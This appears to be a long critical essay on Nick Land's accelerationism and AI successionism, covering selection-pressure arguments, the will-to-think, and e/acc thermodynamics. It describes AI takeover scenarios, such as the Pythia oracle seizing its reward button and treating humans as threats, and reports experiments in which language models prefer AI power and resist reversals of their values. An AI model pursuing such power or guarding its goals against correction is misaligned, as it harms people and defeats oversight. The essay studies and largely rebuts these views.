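A machine has good reason to guard its goals, but the goals found in a population of machines could change even if no machine changed its own, because machines with unhelpful goals would lose out. The strongest recent version of Land's case, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, relies on this. Lumpenspace concedes that paperclip makers are possible and that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, but denies that a mind which keeps improving itself among competitors would remain bound to a simple goal it picked up by accident in training.

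The argument starts from the claim that a narrow goal is hard to keep. A machine taking over the solar system to make paperclips has to learn a great deal of physics, and fundamental physics describes only fields and particles. The machine must work out which arrangements of matter count as bent wire, and do so again whenever its ontology (its basic picture of what exists) changes. It also has to go on caring about paperclips after discovering that the goal was an accident, reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that don't have to preserve such a goal.

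The second step is selection for general ability. Intelligence helps an animal in nearly every way of life, unlike a claw, which helps in only one. A machine that wants intelligence for its own sake is already pursuing the trait that selection favors, so lumpenspace expects such machines to prevail in the long run. lumpenspace offers humans as partial evidence. Evolution gave them appetites for food, status and new territory, and their intelligence has redirected these appetites toward monasteries, abstract mathematics and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

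How much this matters depends on what share of its resources a machine must use to look after its goal, which lumpenspace does not estimate. Suppose two machines each gain 10% in every period, but one uses a hundredth of its gains to look after its goal. Its rival's lead will double about every 760 periods. If it uses only a billionth, the doubling takes about 7.6 billion periods. A superintelligence that can store all of physics can presumably also store the definition of a paperclip, so the true share may be very small.

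Some commenters on the essay doubted that a new ontology changes goals much. One pointed out that physics students learn quantum mechanics, which radically changes their picture of the world, without changing their taste in art. Another replied that people who stop believing in God often do change their goals. Goals seem to change when people stop believing in what they cared about, as when a monk loses his faith. Learning about quarks wouldn't have this effect on a paperclip maker, because there would still be paperclips to make.

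### Can useful drives stay useful?

A machine can also use intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. Chess tournaments eliminate a grandmaster who wants to lose, but not one who plays only for the money, provided she wins just as often. Similarly, a paperclip maker that understood its situation would delay making paperclips and put all its resources into growth until it had no serious rivals. Selection acts on what machines do, and while the competition lasted, this machine would behave much like one that valued intelligence for its own sake.

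lumpenspace anticipates the objection and answers that selection also tests whether a machine's motives hold together as it reflects on them and meets things it could not foresee. That might favour simple motives, but "grow now and make paperclips later" is fairly simple.

A machine can stay competitive by postponing its goal only until it starts to pursue it. Once it turns its steel mills over to making paperclips, rivals that keep investing will overtake it, as the mill with faster looms overtook the one whose owner built a country house. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the contest ever ends. If one machine gets far enough ahead to suppress all the others, becoming what Bostrom calls a singleton, it can make paperclips without being overtaken.

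lumpenspace calls this the real crux and replies that being a singleton is "not a retirement plan". The winner would still have to repair itself, police its own descendants and watch for threats it could not fully predict, all of which takes intelligence. But it would need intelligence only as a means. A landlord who hires guards doesn't have to love guarding. Even if security took up 99% of the machine's resources, the remaining 1% of a galaxy would make a great many paperclips.

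Another reader questioned whether selection favours intelligence at all, and gave ants as an example. Ants thrive by fitting their surroundings closely, even though they can adapt only at the slow pace of evolution. Software can copy itself easily and adopt useful methods from its competitors, so huge numbers of simple programs might beat a few brilliant ones. lumpenspace answers that ants aren't competing with people to control the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. Bacteria are a harder case for this answer, because they keep evolving resistance to the antibiotics people have used against them since the 1940s.

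Intelligence can also stop being worth the resources it uses. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A machine that valued thinking for its own sake would keep devoting resources to it after it had stopped being useful for anything else, and would then be as handicapped as a machine that valued paperclips.

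To his or her credit, lumpenspace lists findings that would count against the argument:

- More capable models keep exactly the goals they were trained on, even when their ontology changes a great deal.
- Machines that can modify themselves protect the goals they started with and do not drift towards keeping more options open.
- Agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence, in complex environments.
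- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in machines.
- A singleton fixes a simple goal in place before selection has time to act.

The last of these would come too late to help anyone decide what to do, but researchers could look for the others now.

### Taylor's middle position

Taylor thinks Bostrom and Land are both wrong. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and goals as independent, while Land holds that minds come to want the same thing as they become more intelligent. Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" is that more intelligence changes what a mind wants but does not lead all minds to want the same thing.

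Goals and intelligence are not completely independent. One reason is that a mind has to be able to think of something before it can have a preference about it. In Taylor's example, a rabbit has no view on the best way to turn the stars into computers. If it became a genius it could form one, but its old liking for clover would not settle what that view should be. Another reason is that finding and removing every circular preference takes an immense amount of computation, so weak minds will have more of them than strong ones.

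Taylor also rejects Land's diagonal, because removing the contradictions from a set of goals still leaves many possible sets. For example, a perfectly consistent mind can prefer Memphis to Chicago or Chicago to Memphis, as long as its other preferences fit.

Bostrom could accept most of this, since his thesis already allows for exceptions. Taylor's points are more serious objections to the stronger thesis popular on LessWrong. They also challenge the hope that an AI could preserve human values forever. People have no settled preferences about most of what a superintelligence could do, so there may be no single correct way to extend their values. Nobody knows how far the relationship between intelligence and goals is from orthogonal. Taylor gives no way to measure this and suspects that the geometric metaphor may already be overstretched.

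Taylor also predicts that a friendly AI and a paperclip maker would agree about most things for the next million years or so. Both would turn much of the Earth into computers, harvest the sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. They would differ only in the far future, over what Taylor calls "luxury consumerism", when one would build something like a human utopia and the other would build paperclips. Even if Taylor is right about the paperclip maker, many people would not call an AI friendly if it turned much of the Earth into computers. The difference Taylor treats as a luxury also includes whether anyone is left alive to enjoy the result.

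### What AI systems show so far

Experiments on language models bear on parts of this dispute. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether such models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models these events in pairs and asked which of the two each model would prefer, repeating questions with the options in the opposite order to cancel out any habit of picking the first. They then gave each event *x* a score μ(*x*) for how much a model liked it, and a variance σ²(*x*) for how unsteady that liking was. They chose the numbers so that the formula

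P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

came as close as possible to the model's answers. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the quantity in brackets into a probability. A value of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%. If a model often contradicted itself, no set of scores would fit its answers well.

The fit improved with the models' capability, measured by their scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a circle like the one about Memphis. Random answers would produce circles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The largest models also chose their own top-scoring option more than 60% of the time on open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a Boston museum.

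Consistency alone is weak evidence that a model values anything. A program that always preferred whichever description came first in the alphabet would have no circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on 20 two-step scenarios in which the first step made a good or bad outcome more likely. Larger models tended to value the first step according to where it was likely to lead, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. The pattern, which an alphabetical program would not show, suggests that the models treat some things as means. This is a problem for the view that the difference between means and ends breaks down as intelligence grows.

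More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much the same text. The similarity could also support Land's diagonal, but the content of the preferences fits the shared-text explanation better. The models clustered together politically, and GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It is hard to see how a drive towards greater intelligence would produce such preferences.

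The results on power give Land mixed support. Models had a moderate preference for outcomes that would give an AI power without force, but this preference did not change with capability. More capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, though a few capable models were exceptions. If intelligence brought the Omohundro drives as ends, the preferences for gaining power with and without force should both have grown with capability. But companies train their models to sound harmless, and a model might not reveal such a preference when asked directly.

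The study also contains some evidence about whether values last. When Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preferences had flipped, larger models showed a stronger preference against big reversals. Omohundro and Bostrom would expect this, although the researchers stress that it does not show models actively resisting changes to their values. In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly whose members were based on US census profiles. The model's political bias fell, including in some situations outside the training examples, so people could still change its values.

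None of this tests open-ended selection. The models did not compete for resources or leave descendants, they could not rewrite themselves and then live with the results, and their answers had no consequences for them. Companies do select among models, but they do it the way dog breeders do, keeping the ones that customers and testers like. A real test would need machines that copied and altered themselves over many generations, with the unsuccessful ones disappearing and no person choosing the winners. Researchers could try a small version in a simulated world, but they would have to decide what counted as food in it, and that choice could determine whether intelligent machines or simple ones survived. The models in the 2025 study are also well behind today's, so the trends it found may not have continued.

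### Goals that win and goals worth having

Even if Land is right that every powerful mind will end up wanting more intelligence above all, winning out would not make that goal good, any more than it makes the growth of capital good. lumpenspace, replying to the worry that value is fragile, suggests that value might mean richer thought, understanding and beauty, which need not depend on human brains. That may be true, but the selection argument only gives us a reason to expect more intelligence, not more beauty, unless beauty helps a machine win.

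The matter would also remain unsettled if Bostrom were right that almost any goal can go with great intelligence. A superintelligence could then have an excellent goal or a dreadful one, and people would still have to work out which goals are good.

One argument against orthogonality is that there are moral facts, which every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on. If so, such minds would share goals, and those goals would be good. Bostrom responds with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, and Bostrom is willing to grant that. But the man could still be a superb planner, and so could a machine that lacked whatever it takes to recognise moral facts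 or to care about them.

Land could not use the moral argument in any case, since he rejects purposes from outside nature. Pollack thinks that if Land is right about nature, people are free to choose whatever goals they like. He might choose the health and happiness of human societies, or loving his neighbour, and he ends by declaring himself "with the monkeys". Land's account of the drives gives Pollack no reason to change his mind. For that, Land has to rely on what he calls the will-to-think, the drive to increase intelligence even at the risk of overturning one's present values.

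## Does Land give a reason to welcome a future without humans?

Land's main argument for welcoming the end of humanity is in a blog post called "Will-to-Think". The argument is more careful than his reputation suggests, but his other writing makes it hard to tell what he wants. He predicts humanity's end, dramatizes it and encourages its causes, and he seldom says which of these he is doing.

### Prediction, provocation and endorsement

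Land's line "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" is a prediction, and a vague one. It could mean that everyone will die, or that people will alter themselves so much that nobody today would call their descendants human. "Meltdown", where the line appears, begins "The story goes like this". Urbanomic's *Editors' Introduction* to *Fanged Noumena* describes Land's writings as a mixture of genres, populated by morbid cults, rogue AIs and the "Turing cops" who chase them. He still makes forecasts like this. d'Ancona quotes a post on X in which Land says planetary civilization has three years left unless somebody sorts out "the women question".

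Some of it was literally a performance. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher and one of Land's most persistent critics, describes a 1996 conference. Instead of reading a paper, Land hid behind the stage and croaked invocations over a soundtrack under the name DogHead SurGeri. Nobody in the audience could have learned from this whether he wanted the human race to end.

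*The Thirst for Annihilation* is mostly about a different kind of ending, in which a self dissolves in ecstasy, as a mystic's might. Land calls it "an essay in atheistic religion" in the subtitle. Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) shows how he pushes to an extreme Freud's death drive, the idea that living things strive to return to the inanimate state they came from. Land writes of a force that draws desire out of "the cage of man" and towards death, and even skeletons annoy him because they keep a recognisable human shape after the flesh has rotted. But ecstasy needs somebody to feel it, so the book gives no reason to prefer a planet with nobody on it.

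"Pythia Unbound", a later blog post, comes much closer to endorsement. In it Land retells a cautionary tale from Bostrom's circle at Oxford. People build an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, and press a button to reward it for good answers. The oracle is so helpful that they come to trust it, and they follow its recipe for curing a disease, which produces tiny machines that the oracle controls. It then turns much of the Earth into equipment for pressing and guarding its button, and lists humans among the threats to the button. Land names the oracle Pythia, after the priestess at Delphi, and takes its side. He dislikes the story's button because he finds it absurd that such a powerful mind would stay devoted to one.

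Land has also made plain value judgments. In another post, "Romantic Delusion", he writes that "the organization of society to meet human needs is a degraded perversion". He told Lê about some American communists who want to speed up capitalism because they expect it to abolish work and give people free time. Land doubts their theory, but says that if they recommend acceleration, "then I'm your brother". So he endorses acceleration and will ally himself with people who expect it to end in a human paradise. He seems to treat the disappearance of human beings more as a consequence, which he accepts and sometimes relishes, than as his goal.

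### Extinction as a lesson

Lê gives a more philosophical reading, in which extinction matters to Land mainly because it shows people that reality does not depend on them. Kant held that people know the world only as human senses and concepts present it. Some later philosophers went further and doubted that it makes sense to talk about a world apart from any mind. Human extinction poses a problem for them, because the Earth would presumably keep turning with nobody there to experience it.

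This reading also makes sense of Land's fiction. In his posts on "Abstract Horror", he writes that the task of horror is "to make an object of the unknown, as the unknown". In *Philosophy's Dark Heir*, Lê argues against treating Land's two horror novellas as a break from his academic work, which attacked philosophies centred on human beings.

But extinction would leave no one to learn this lesson, and people can learn it without dying. The Earth existed for more than four billion years before humans did, and anyone who accepts this already accepts that the world can exist without us. Lê's reading therefore explains why Land wants people to think about extinction, which may cure them of self-importance, but it gives them no reason to welcome extinction.

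Jessica Taylor's review of Xenosystems presents Land as a realist who wants to understand how the world works before anyone proposes what to do about it. Taylor notes that he is not committed to denying that moral truths exist. In his post "Morality", he says it would be good if people could overcome their natural depravity. He only asks them not to dwell on the subject, because he thinks publicly lamenting immorality turns into a contest to look virtuous, which progressives will win.

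If Taylor is right, it is fair to ask Land what makes the future he describes good. His most direct answer is in "Intelligence and the Good", where he says that even a dim and confused struggle towards greater intelligence is "immanently 'good' (self-improving)". If "good" just means "self-improving", then a mind that makes itself more intelligent is good by definition, but that gives nobody a reason to want such a mind. A burglar who practises picking locks is also improving himself. If "good" has its usual meaning, Land still has to show that greater intelligence is good, and his best attempt is in "Will-to-Think".

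### Gandhi's pill

In a thought experiment often used in writing about AI, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to commit murder. He refuses it because he is against murder now and can see that taking the pill would lead to murders. A machine might protect its goals for a similar reason, as the chess robot did.

Land considers this story "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought" and changes the pill. His version would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent. It might also change his values, perhaps radically, and he cannot predict how, because only a mind that had taken the pill could follow the reasoning. Land calls the desire to take it the will-to-think. His argument goes roughly like this:

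1. Gandhi must either take the pill or refuse it.
2. If he refuses in order to protect his present values, he trusts something above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing.
3. He can't defend that trust consistently, because any defence would itself be a piece of thinking.
4. People who refuse will eventually lose to people who accept.
5. So anyone who wants anything consistently should want more intelligence above all, which Land puts as "what we really want, is Pythia".

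Taylor finds most of this persuasive and would take the pill. The argument also has an appeal that Land's talk of selection and hell lacks, because many people have changed their values by thinking and are glad they did. Someone who grew up believing that women should not vote, and later reasoned her way out of that belief, is unlikely to wish she had protected her earlier values.

### The options Land leaves out

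Land calls the choice a "Boolean dilemma", meaning it has exactly two answers. A commenter on Taylor's review objected that Gandhi has several others. He could look for another way to become more intelligent that is less likely to disturb his values. He could first try to work out what it would mean for a change in values to be a mistake, or which methods of thinking tend to reach correct conclusions in philosophy.

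These options could make a large difference. Suppose the pill has a one in ten chance of making Gandhi cruel, and a small, temporary dose would reveal that effect nine times out of ten. If he tries the small dose first and stops at any bad sign, his risk of becoming permanently cruel falls from 10% to 1%. He loses only a little time, and he is using intelligence to decide how to get more of it, without having to rank anything above it.

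Taylor replied that the pill is unrealistic, and that the important point is that anyone who thinks hard about the questions the commenter listed will probably come out with different values. The commenter answered that some people study the foundations of ethics and conclude that they should keep the values they have. Taylor seems right that serious thought usually changes some of a person's values. But the change is usually gradual, and people can examine the reasons for it along the way and turn back if they find a mistake. Land's Gandhi has to accept all the changes at once, without seeing the reasons for any of them, so a person can strongly favour the gradual process and still refuse the pill.

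One of Land's defenders in the same discussion argued that early humans would not have understood modern goals or morality, and that people today are lucky their ancestors did not hold back for that reason. But almost any outcome could be defended this way. If the pill turned Gandhi into a contented tyrant, the tyrant would also be grateful that Gandhi had swallowed it. Such gratitude shows only that the survivors like what they have become, and Gandhi already knew that this might happen.

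The same defender made a better argument, that curiosity and moral concern seem to grow with intelligence as one goes from a thermostat to a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human being. This is some evidence that the trend will continue. But humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, and both are social mammals that raise helpless young. Their concern for others may owe more to that history than to intelligence. An octopus is intelligent enough to open jars, but it lives mostly alone and dies around the time its eggs hatch. A machine would have had no childhood, although one that learned from human writing might learn some of what people learn as children.

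### A guide and a destination

Even if Gandhi trusts intelligence above everything else as a guide to doing the right thing, it doesn't follow that intelligence is itself the right thing to pursue. A climber may trust her guide completely, but she does so because she wants to reach the summit, not because she wants more guides.

Negarestani makes the same objection by pointing out that he needs oxygen to write but doesn't therefore want oxygen instead of writing. On his analysis, Land uses "want" first for a person's goal, then for something the person has to go through to reach it, and finally for the person's true desire. Land does much the same thing with Böhm-Bawerk's account of capital as a detour on the way to consumption when he treats the detour as the goal. The detour can become very long without becoming the goal.

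Land could reply that he has already answered this, since he thinks nature constantly turns means into ends. Perhaps people first wanted intelligence for the sake of other things, and some now want it for its own sake. But that only describes how the desire might arise. It doesn't give people who lack the desire a reason to adopt it, and they are the people Land is trying to convince.

The word "intelligence" is a further problem. In ordinary speech, an intelligent person has good judgment, and it sounds foolish to trust anything above good judgment. But in the post "What is Intelligence?", Land defines intelligence as the ability to produce local order by guiding things into arrangements that would be very unlikely to occur by chance. A warehouse holding a trillion identical paperclips in perfect rows is such an arrangement. On this definition, a mind could become more intelligent without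 getting any better at telling right from wrong, and Gandhi would have little reason to trust its moral judgment. The argument is most persuasive when a reader has the everyday meaning in mind, but Land's forecast about machines relies on the technical one.

### Thinking about whether to think

Land is proudest of the claim that nobody can argue against the will-to-think without obeying it. He writes that "we cannot, of course, agree to think about it without already deciding." He calls refusal on principle "self-destructively contradictory" because the person refusing has to use the thinking he declines to trust.

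This argument works against someone who rejects thinking altogether, but hardly anybody does. Gandhi is deciding whether to become much more intelligent without knowing what he would lose, and he can use the intelligence he already has to decide. Homer's Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he says until the ship has passed. He thinks carefully about his own future judgment and concludes that he should not rely on it, which is not a contradiction.

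The argument also counts against taking the pill. Gandhi would be choosing with his present mind and values, which Land says are too limited to be his final guide. If they are too limited to justify refusing the pill, it is hard to see how they could justify the irreversible choice to take it.

A more modest principle survives. In replying to readers, Taylor says that people should think about what is valuable, and should trust the values they reach by thinking over the ones they began with. This is good advice. It rules out clinging to a belief for fear that an argument might undermine it, and Land is right that many people do this. Taylor adds that the will-to-think can coexist with other values, such as wanting friends, and that a person who admits to those values may think more clearly than one who suppresses them.

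### Who is going to win?

Near the end of the post, Land imagines some people deciding to think and others deciding not to, and asks, "Who's going to win?" He says only that the people who refuse to think can't work through the question without undermining themselves. Elsewhere he is more definite, and claims that an intelligence that improves itself will outcompete any that does not. Negarestani replies that outcompeting others does not make the winner justified. He also thinks Land misdescribes what winning shows. Hearts thump, but natural selection favoured them for pumping blood, and the thumping came along with it. Similarly, the winners of a contest may all be intelligent but have won because of something else, such as money or an early start. We can't say that the contest favoured intelligence until someone has shown which trait made the difference.

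The prospect of losing can still be a reason to take the pill, depending on what a person wants. If Gandhi refuses it and more ruthless people take it, they may defeat everything he cares about. That is a reason for him to accept some risk to his values, provided that enough of them are likely to survive. But if the pill will probably replace his values, he gains nothing by being on the winning side.

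The claim that refusal is "historically unsustainable" isn't obviously true either. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, generally end formal schooling at about fourteen and adopt new machines slowly, if at all. Their population doubles roughly every twenty years. Land could answer, correctly, that a state with a modern army protects them. Without that protection they might not last long. But their survival then depends on whether the strong are willing to protect people who choose differently, which is partly a question of values.

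### Does anybody have to die?

In Land's story, Gandhi survives: he takes a pill that makes him far more intelligent and perhaps changes what he wants. Yet by the end of the post, Land is discussing Pythia, which is a separate machine. A person can want to become wiser without having any reason to want something wiser to replace him. For example, a man who longs to play the violin beautifully would not get his wish if somebody killed him and gave the violin to a virtuoso.

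If the will-to-think gives us a reason to do anything, it supports better schools, longer lives in which to learn, and perhaps drugs or implants that improve memory. It could also support building thinking machines alongside people. To justify a future without humans, Land also needs to claim that only intelligence matters, and that it does not matter who or what has it. Keeping people alive would then be wasteful wherever a machine could think more with the same materials and energy.

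Humans use very little energy, however, compared with what the sun gives off. All human energy use comes to about 20 trillion watts, while the sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A civilization that had harnessed the whole sun could therefore leave humanity its present energy supply by giving up about one part in twenty trillion of its power. The share would be much larger while the machines were still confined to the Earth, and a mind that cared only about intelligence would want even the last fraction. But a mind that cared even slightly about anything else to do with people could easily spare the energy to keep them. Extinction follows only if intelligence is the sole good, and nothing in the story of the pill supports that.

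### Can Land ask anyone to believe him?

Ray Brassier, who edited *Fanged Noumena* with Robin Mackay, raised a deeper difficulty at a symposium on accelerationism in London in 2010. Land's early philosophy gives up the idea that thinking represents the world and treats thinking as one more material process, which can be more or less intense. But if intensity is the only standard, Land has no way to say that his theory is true, or that anyone who rejects it is making a mistake.

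Negarestani directs a similar objection at the later Land and at Lê, who defended Land in a 2019 article called "Spirit in the Crypt". Lê suggests that only time will tell who is right, and that superior minds will correct human ideas better than human argument could. Negarestani answers that this is itself an argument, because anyone who says that reality will settle the dispute is giving a reason to trust reality over debate and expects people to find it a good one. They can't consistently do that while holding that reasons carry no weight.

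The best reply available to Land begins with how science tests ideas. Doctors learn whether a drug works by giving it to some patients and not to others and comparing their recoveries, rather than by debating it. Plenty of persuasive theories have failed this kind of test. "Experiments that cannot cull are imperfect recollections of the primordial battlefield," Land writes, meaning that a test is useful only if it can eliminate a bad idea. He sees markets the same way, since two firms that disagree about how to run a business can each try their own way and see which survives. Human standards of argument also come from a single species with a limited brain. A better mind might discard some of them, just as physicists discarded the once obvious rule that whether two events are simultaneous does not depend on the observer.

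Land could also use reasons without ultimately trusting them, perhaps borrowing his opponents' standards only to show that those standards fail. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus took a similar view of his own arguments, comparing them to a purgative drug that leaves the body along with what it removes.

The reply from science is a good one, and Negarestani also wants claims to face tests that could show them to be wrong. But a drug trial works only because people have agreed beforehand what counts as success. It can show that more patients recovered, but not that recovery was worth wanting, and a trial that counted deaths as successes could be run in the same way. Competition can similarly show which minds last longest, but somebody still has to judge whether lasting matters. Scepticism removes Land's reasons for acceleration along with everyone else's reasons against it. Sextus hoped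 it would leave people calm, so it would be odd for a sceptic to rush to build a superintelligence.

This objection does not show that Land's forecast is wrong. People downstream of a dam should leave if they hear a recorded warning that it is about to burst, even though a recording cannot have reasons for a claim. But they would need a further reason to be pleased about the flood, just as we would need a reason beyond Land's forecast to welcome a future without humans.

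Negarestani thinks being human, in the sense that matters, is a status that belongs to anything that can give reasons, accept correction and keep its commitments. It doesn't depend on having a human body, and he isn't asking for the future to belong to one species. A machine could acquire this status, and people would then have no right to treat it as a tool. But a machine that people could only fear or obey would not qualify, however intelligent it was. Neither would Land's Pythia, which stops answering questions as soon as it no longer needs anyone to press the button.

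## How do other advocates of replacement by AI differ from Land?

Land wants intelligence to grow and accepts the loss of humanity as a consequence. Other advocates of replacement by AI usually want something more specific from it, such as a resemblance to its makers or a richer inner life than ours. They could therefore be disappointed by a machine that satisfied Land, and their views may survive an argument that refutes his.

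"Replacement" can also mean two things. People could lose control, so that AI makes the decisions that shape the world while people go on living in it. Or they could stop being the beings whose experience matters, because only machines remain to feel anything. Land expects people to lose control and then to disappear, but one can happen without the other. A couple who hand their farm to their daughter no longer decide what to plant, but they still enjoy walking in the orchard. Conversely, machines could outlive everyone and still carry out instructions that people had left them. Even firm opponents of successionism might accept losing a little control, for instance to an AI that handled planning applications and could not take bribes.

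### Machines as children

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose ideas Land borrowed for "Machinic Desire", described future machines as humanity's children in the title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. In a passage that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Moravec says he is less alarmed than many people because he considers these machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". He thought humans should give them every advantage and bow out once humans had nothing left to contribute.

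Moravec's forecast resembles Land's, but Moravec hopes the machines will inherit something from us, while Land calls man a drag on capital. Moravec calls the machines children, and he would have no reason to do so if they kept nothing of human thought or culture.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is more concerned with how people treat AI. Parents guide and teach their children, he says, "but ultimately, they grow into their own beings", and he expects the same of AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he also argued that succession is inevitable because nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. This is close to Land's argument about coordination, although Sutton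 says the successors could include enhanced humans.

Both views rely heavily on comparing AI to children. But parents let go gradually, after watching a child's character develop for years, and a child is born with much of its parents' nature. Grown children also don't usually need their parents' house and food to themselves. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2018 that it is just as realistic to compare AI to the companies people create. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe doing some strange equivalent of maximizing profit, and few people would feel a parent's pride in that.

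### The will of the universe

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the name Beff Jezos, bases his case on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Matter that receives a flow of energy rearranges itself to capture more of that energy and convert it to entropy.
2. The universe therefore strongly favours futures full of things that do this well.
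3. Life, intelligence and capitalism do it better and better.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help it along.

Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out. A hot cup of coffee in a cold room could drive a tiny engine, but once the coffee and the room are at the same temperature, it can't. The energy still exists, but it can no longer do work. Free energy is energy that can still do work, and a process dissipates energy when it turns free energy into waste heat.

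*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that consciousness will have to move into something other than biology to reach the stars, but it does not call for anyone's death. In it, only parts of the movement, including Verdon, describe themselves as post-humanist. Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles just want new technology sooner.

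Verdon also wants the successors to be conscious, which Land seldom mentions. The notes dismiss the worry about "zombie" intelligences that feel nothing, on the grounds that conscious ones would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this, and chess programs already beat every human player without any sign of feeling anything. If the claim is false, the unrestrained competition that e/acc recommends could produce successors that feel nothing, which its founders would regret.

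### Does physics favour intelligence?

The physics comes from Jeremy England. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), which he wrote with colleagues, argues that when an outside source keeps pushing energy through matter, the matter should tend to pass through organized states that are unusually good at absorbing and dissipating that energy. England calls this dissipative adaptation. The argument does not depend on natural selection or even on anything copying itself.

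It starts from a rule about running a process backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = *e*^(*Q*/*kT*)

Here *Q* is the heat the process gives off, *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so *kT* is about the energy of random thermal motion. A change that gives off 10 *kT* is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse. This is why billiard balls roll to a stop on the cloth, but the warmth of the cloth never sets them rolling again.

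To compare two possible outcomes, A and B, England combines the rule for each. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, goes through the derivation. If A and B have the same internal energy, the result has this form:

P(A) / P(B) = (*R*ₐ / *R*ᵦ) × (*D*ₐ / *D*ᵦ)

*D* increases with the energy that the system absorbs and dissipates on its way to an outcome, and *R* is the chance of the reverse journey. If every route to A dissipates 5 *kT* and every route to B only 2 *kT*, the second fraction is *e*³, which favours A by about 20 to 1. But if the reverse journey from A is also a thousand times less likely than the one from B, B is favoured by about 50 to 1. The e/acc argument relies on *D* and leaves out *R*, which depends on most of the chemistry and is nearly impossible to calculate for anything as complicated as a cell.

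So the formula does not imply that matter always gets better at dissipating energy. In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015), England warns that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", a passage that a commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes. A singer who hits the right note transfers energy to a wine glass until it breaks, and the shards absorb the next note poorly. Marsh describes a simulated chemical system, studied by England and others, that ended up in states less able to absorb work than its earlier states.

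Quanta Magazine reported in 2017 that two computer experiments appeared to support the theory, though what they meant for real life remained speculative. But more dissipation does not reliably make living things work better. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) modelled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, at fuel concentrations from 1 to 10 millimoles per litre. Kinesin was most efficient at about 3.5 millimoles per litre. Beyond that point, extra fuel increased dissipation but reduced efficiency. Their model of a daily body clock also kept its most regular time at an intermediate rate of dissipation.

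Sunlight gives a simpler example of dissipation without life. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that a tree stores some of the sun's energy for a while before releasing it as heat, whereas bare soil turns it into heat straight away. It adds that Mercury, which has no known life, receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth, because it is smaller but closer to the Sun. One commenter thinks that a tree does dissipate more than soil, and the author replies that this depends on factors such as the soil's colour. A dark solar panel wired to a heater might dissipate more than either.

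At the scale of the universe, the argument fails more badly. England's theory is about systems that something outside them supplies with energy, and nobody knows of anything outside the universe that does this. Life also contributes almost nothing to the total entropy. According to Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, most earlier studies agree that supermassive black holes are probably the largest store of entropy inside the universe. The entropy of a black hole is proportional to the square of its mass. In units of Boltzmann's constant, it is about

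10⁷⁷ × (mass / mass of the Sun)²

The black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with about 4.3 million times the mass of the Sun, therefore has an entropy of about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Profumo and colleagues put the entropy of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, at 5.2 × 10⁸⁹ across the observable universe. So this one black hole has more than three times the entropy of all that radiation.

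Anyone who wanted to maximize entropy should therefore throw planets into black holes, whether or not anyone lives on them. The forum post describes a hypothetical civilization that uses all the energy of its galaxy and then stops two small black holes from colliding near an inhabited system. By stopping that one collision, the civilization would prevent more entropy than it could have produced since the universe began.

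Verdon could reply that he never wanted entropy for its own sake, and the notes do describe converting energy "to utility at grander and grander scales". But then he has to explain what counts as utility and who benefits, which he can't derive from thermodynamics. A reader who commented on the notes imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her body to feed younger living things. Even if the doctor is right about the nitrogen cycle, the woman still has good reason to find another doctor.

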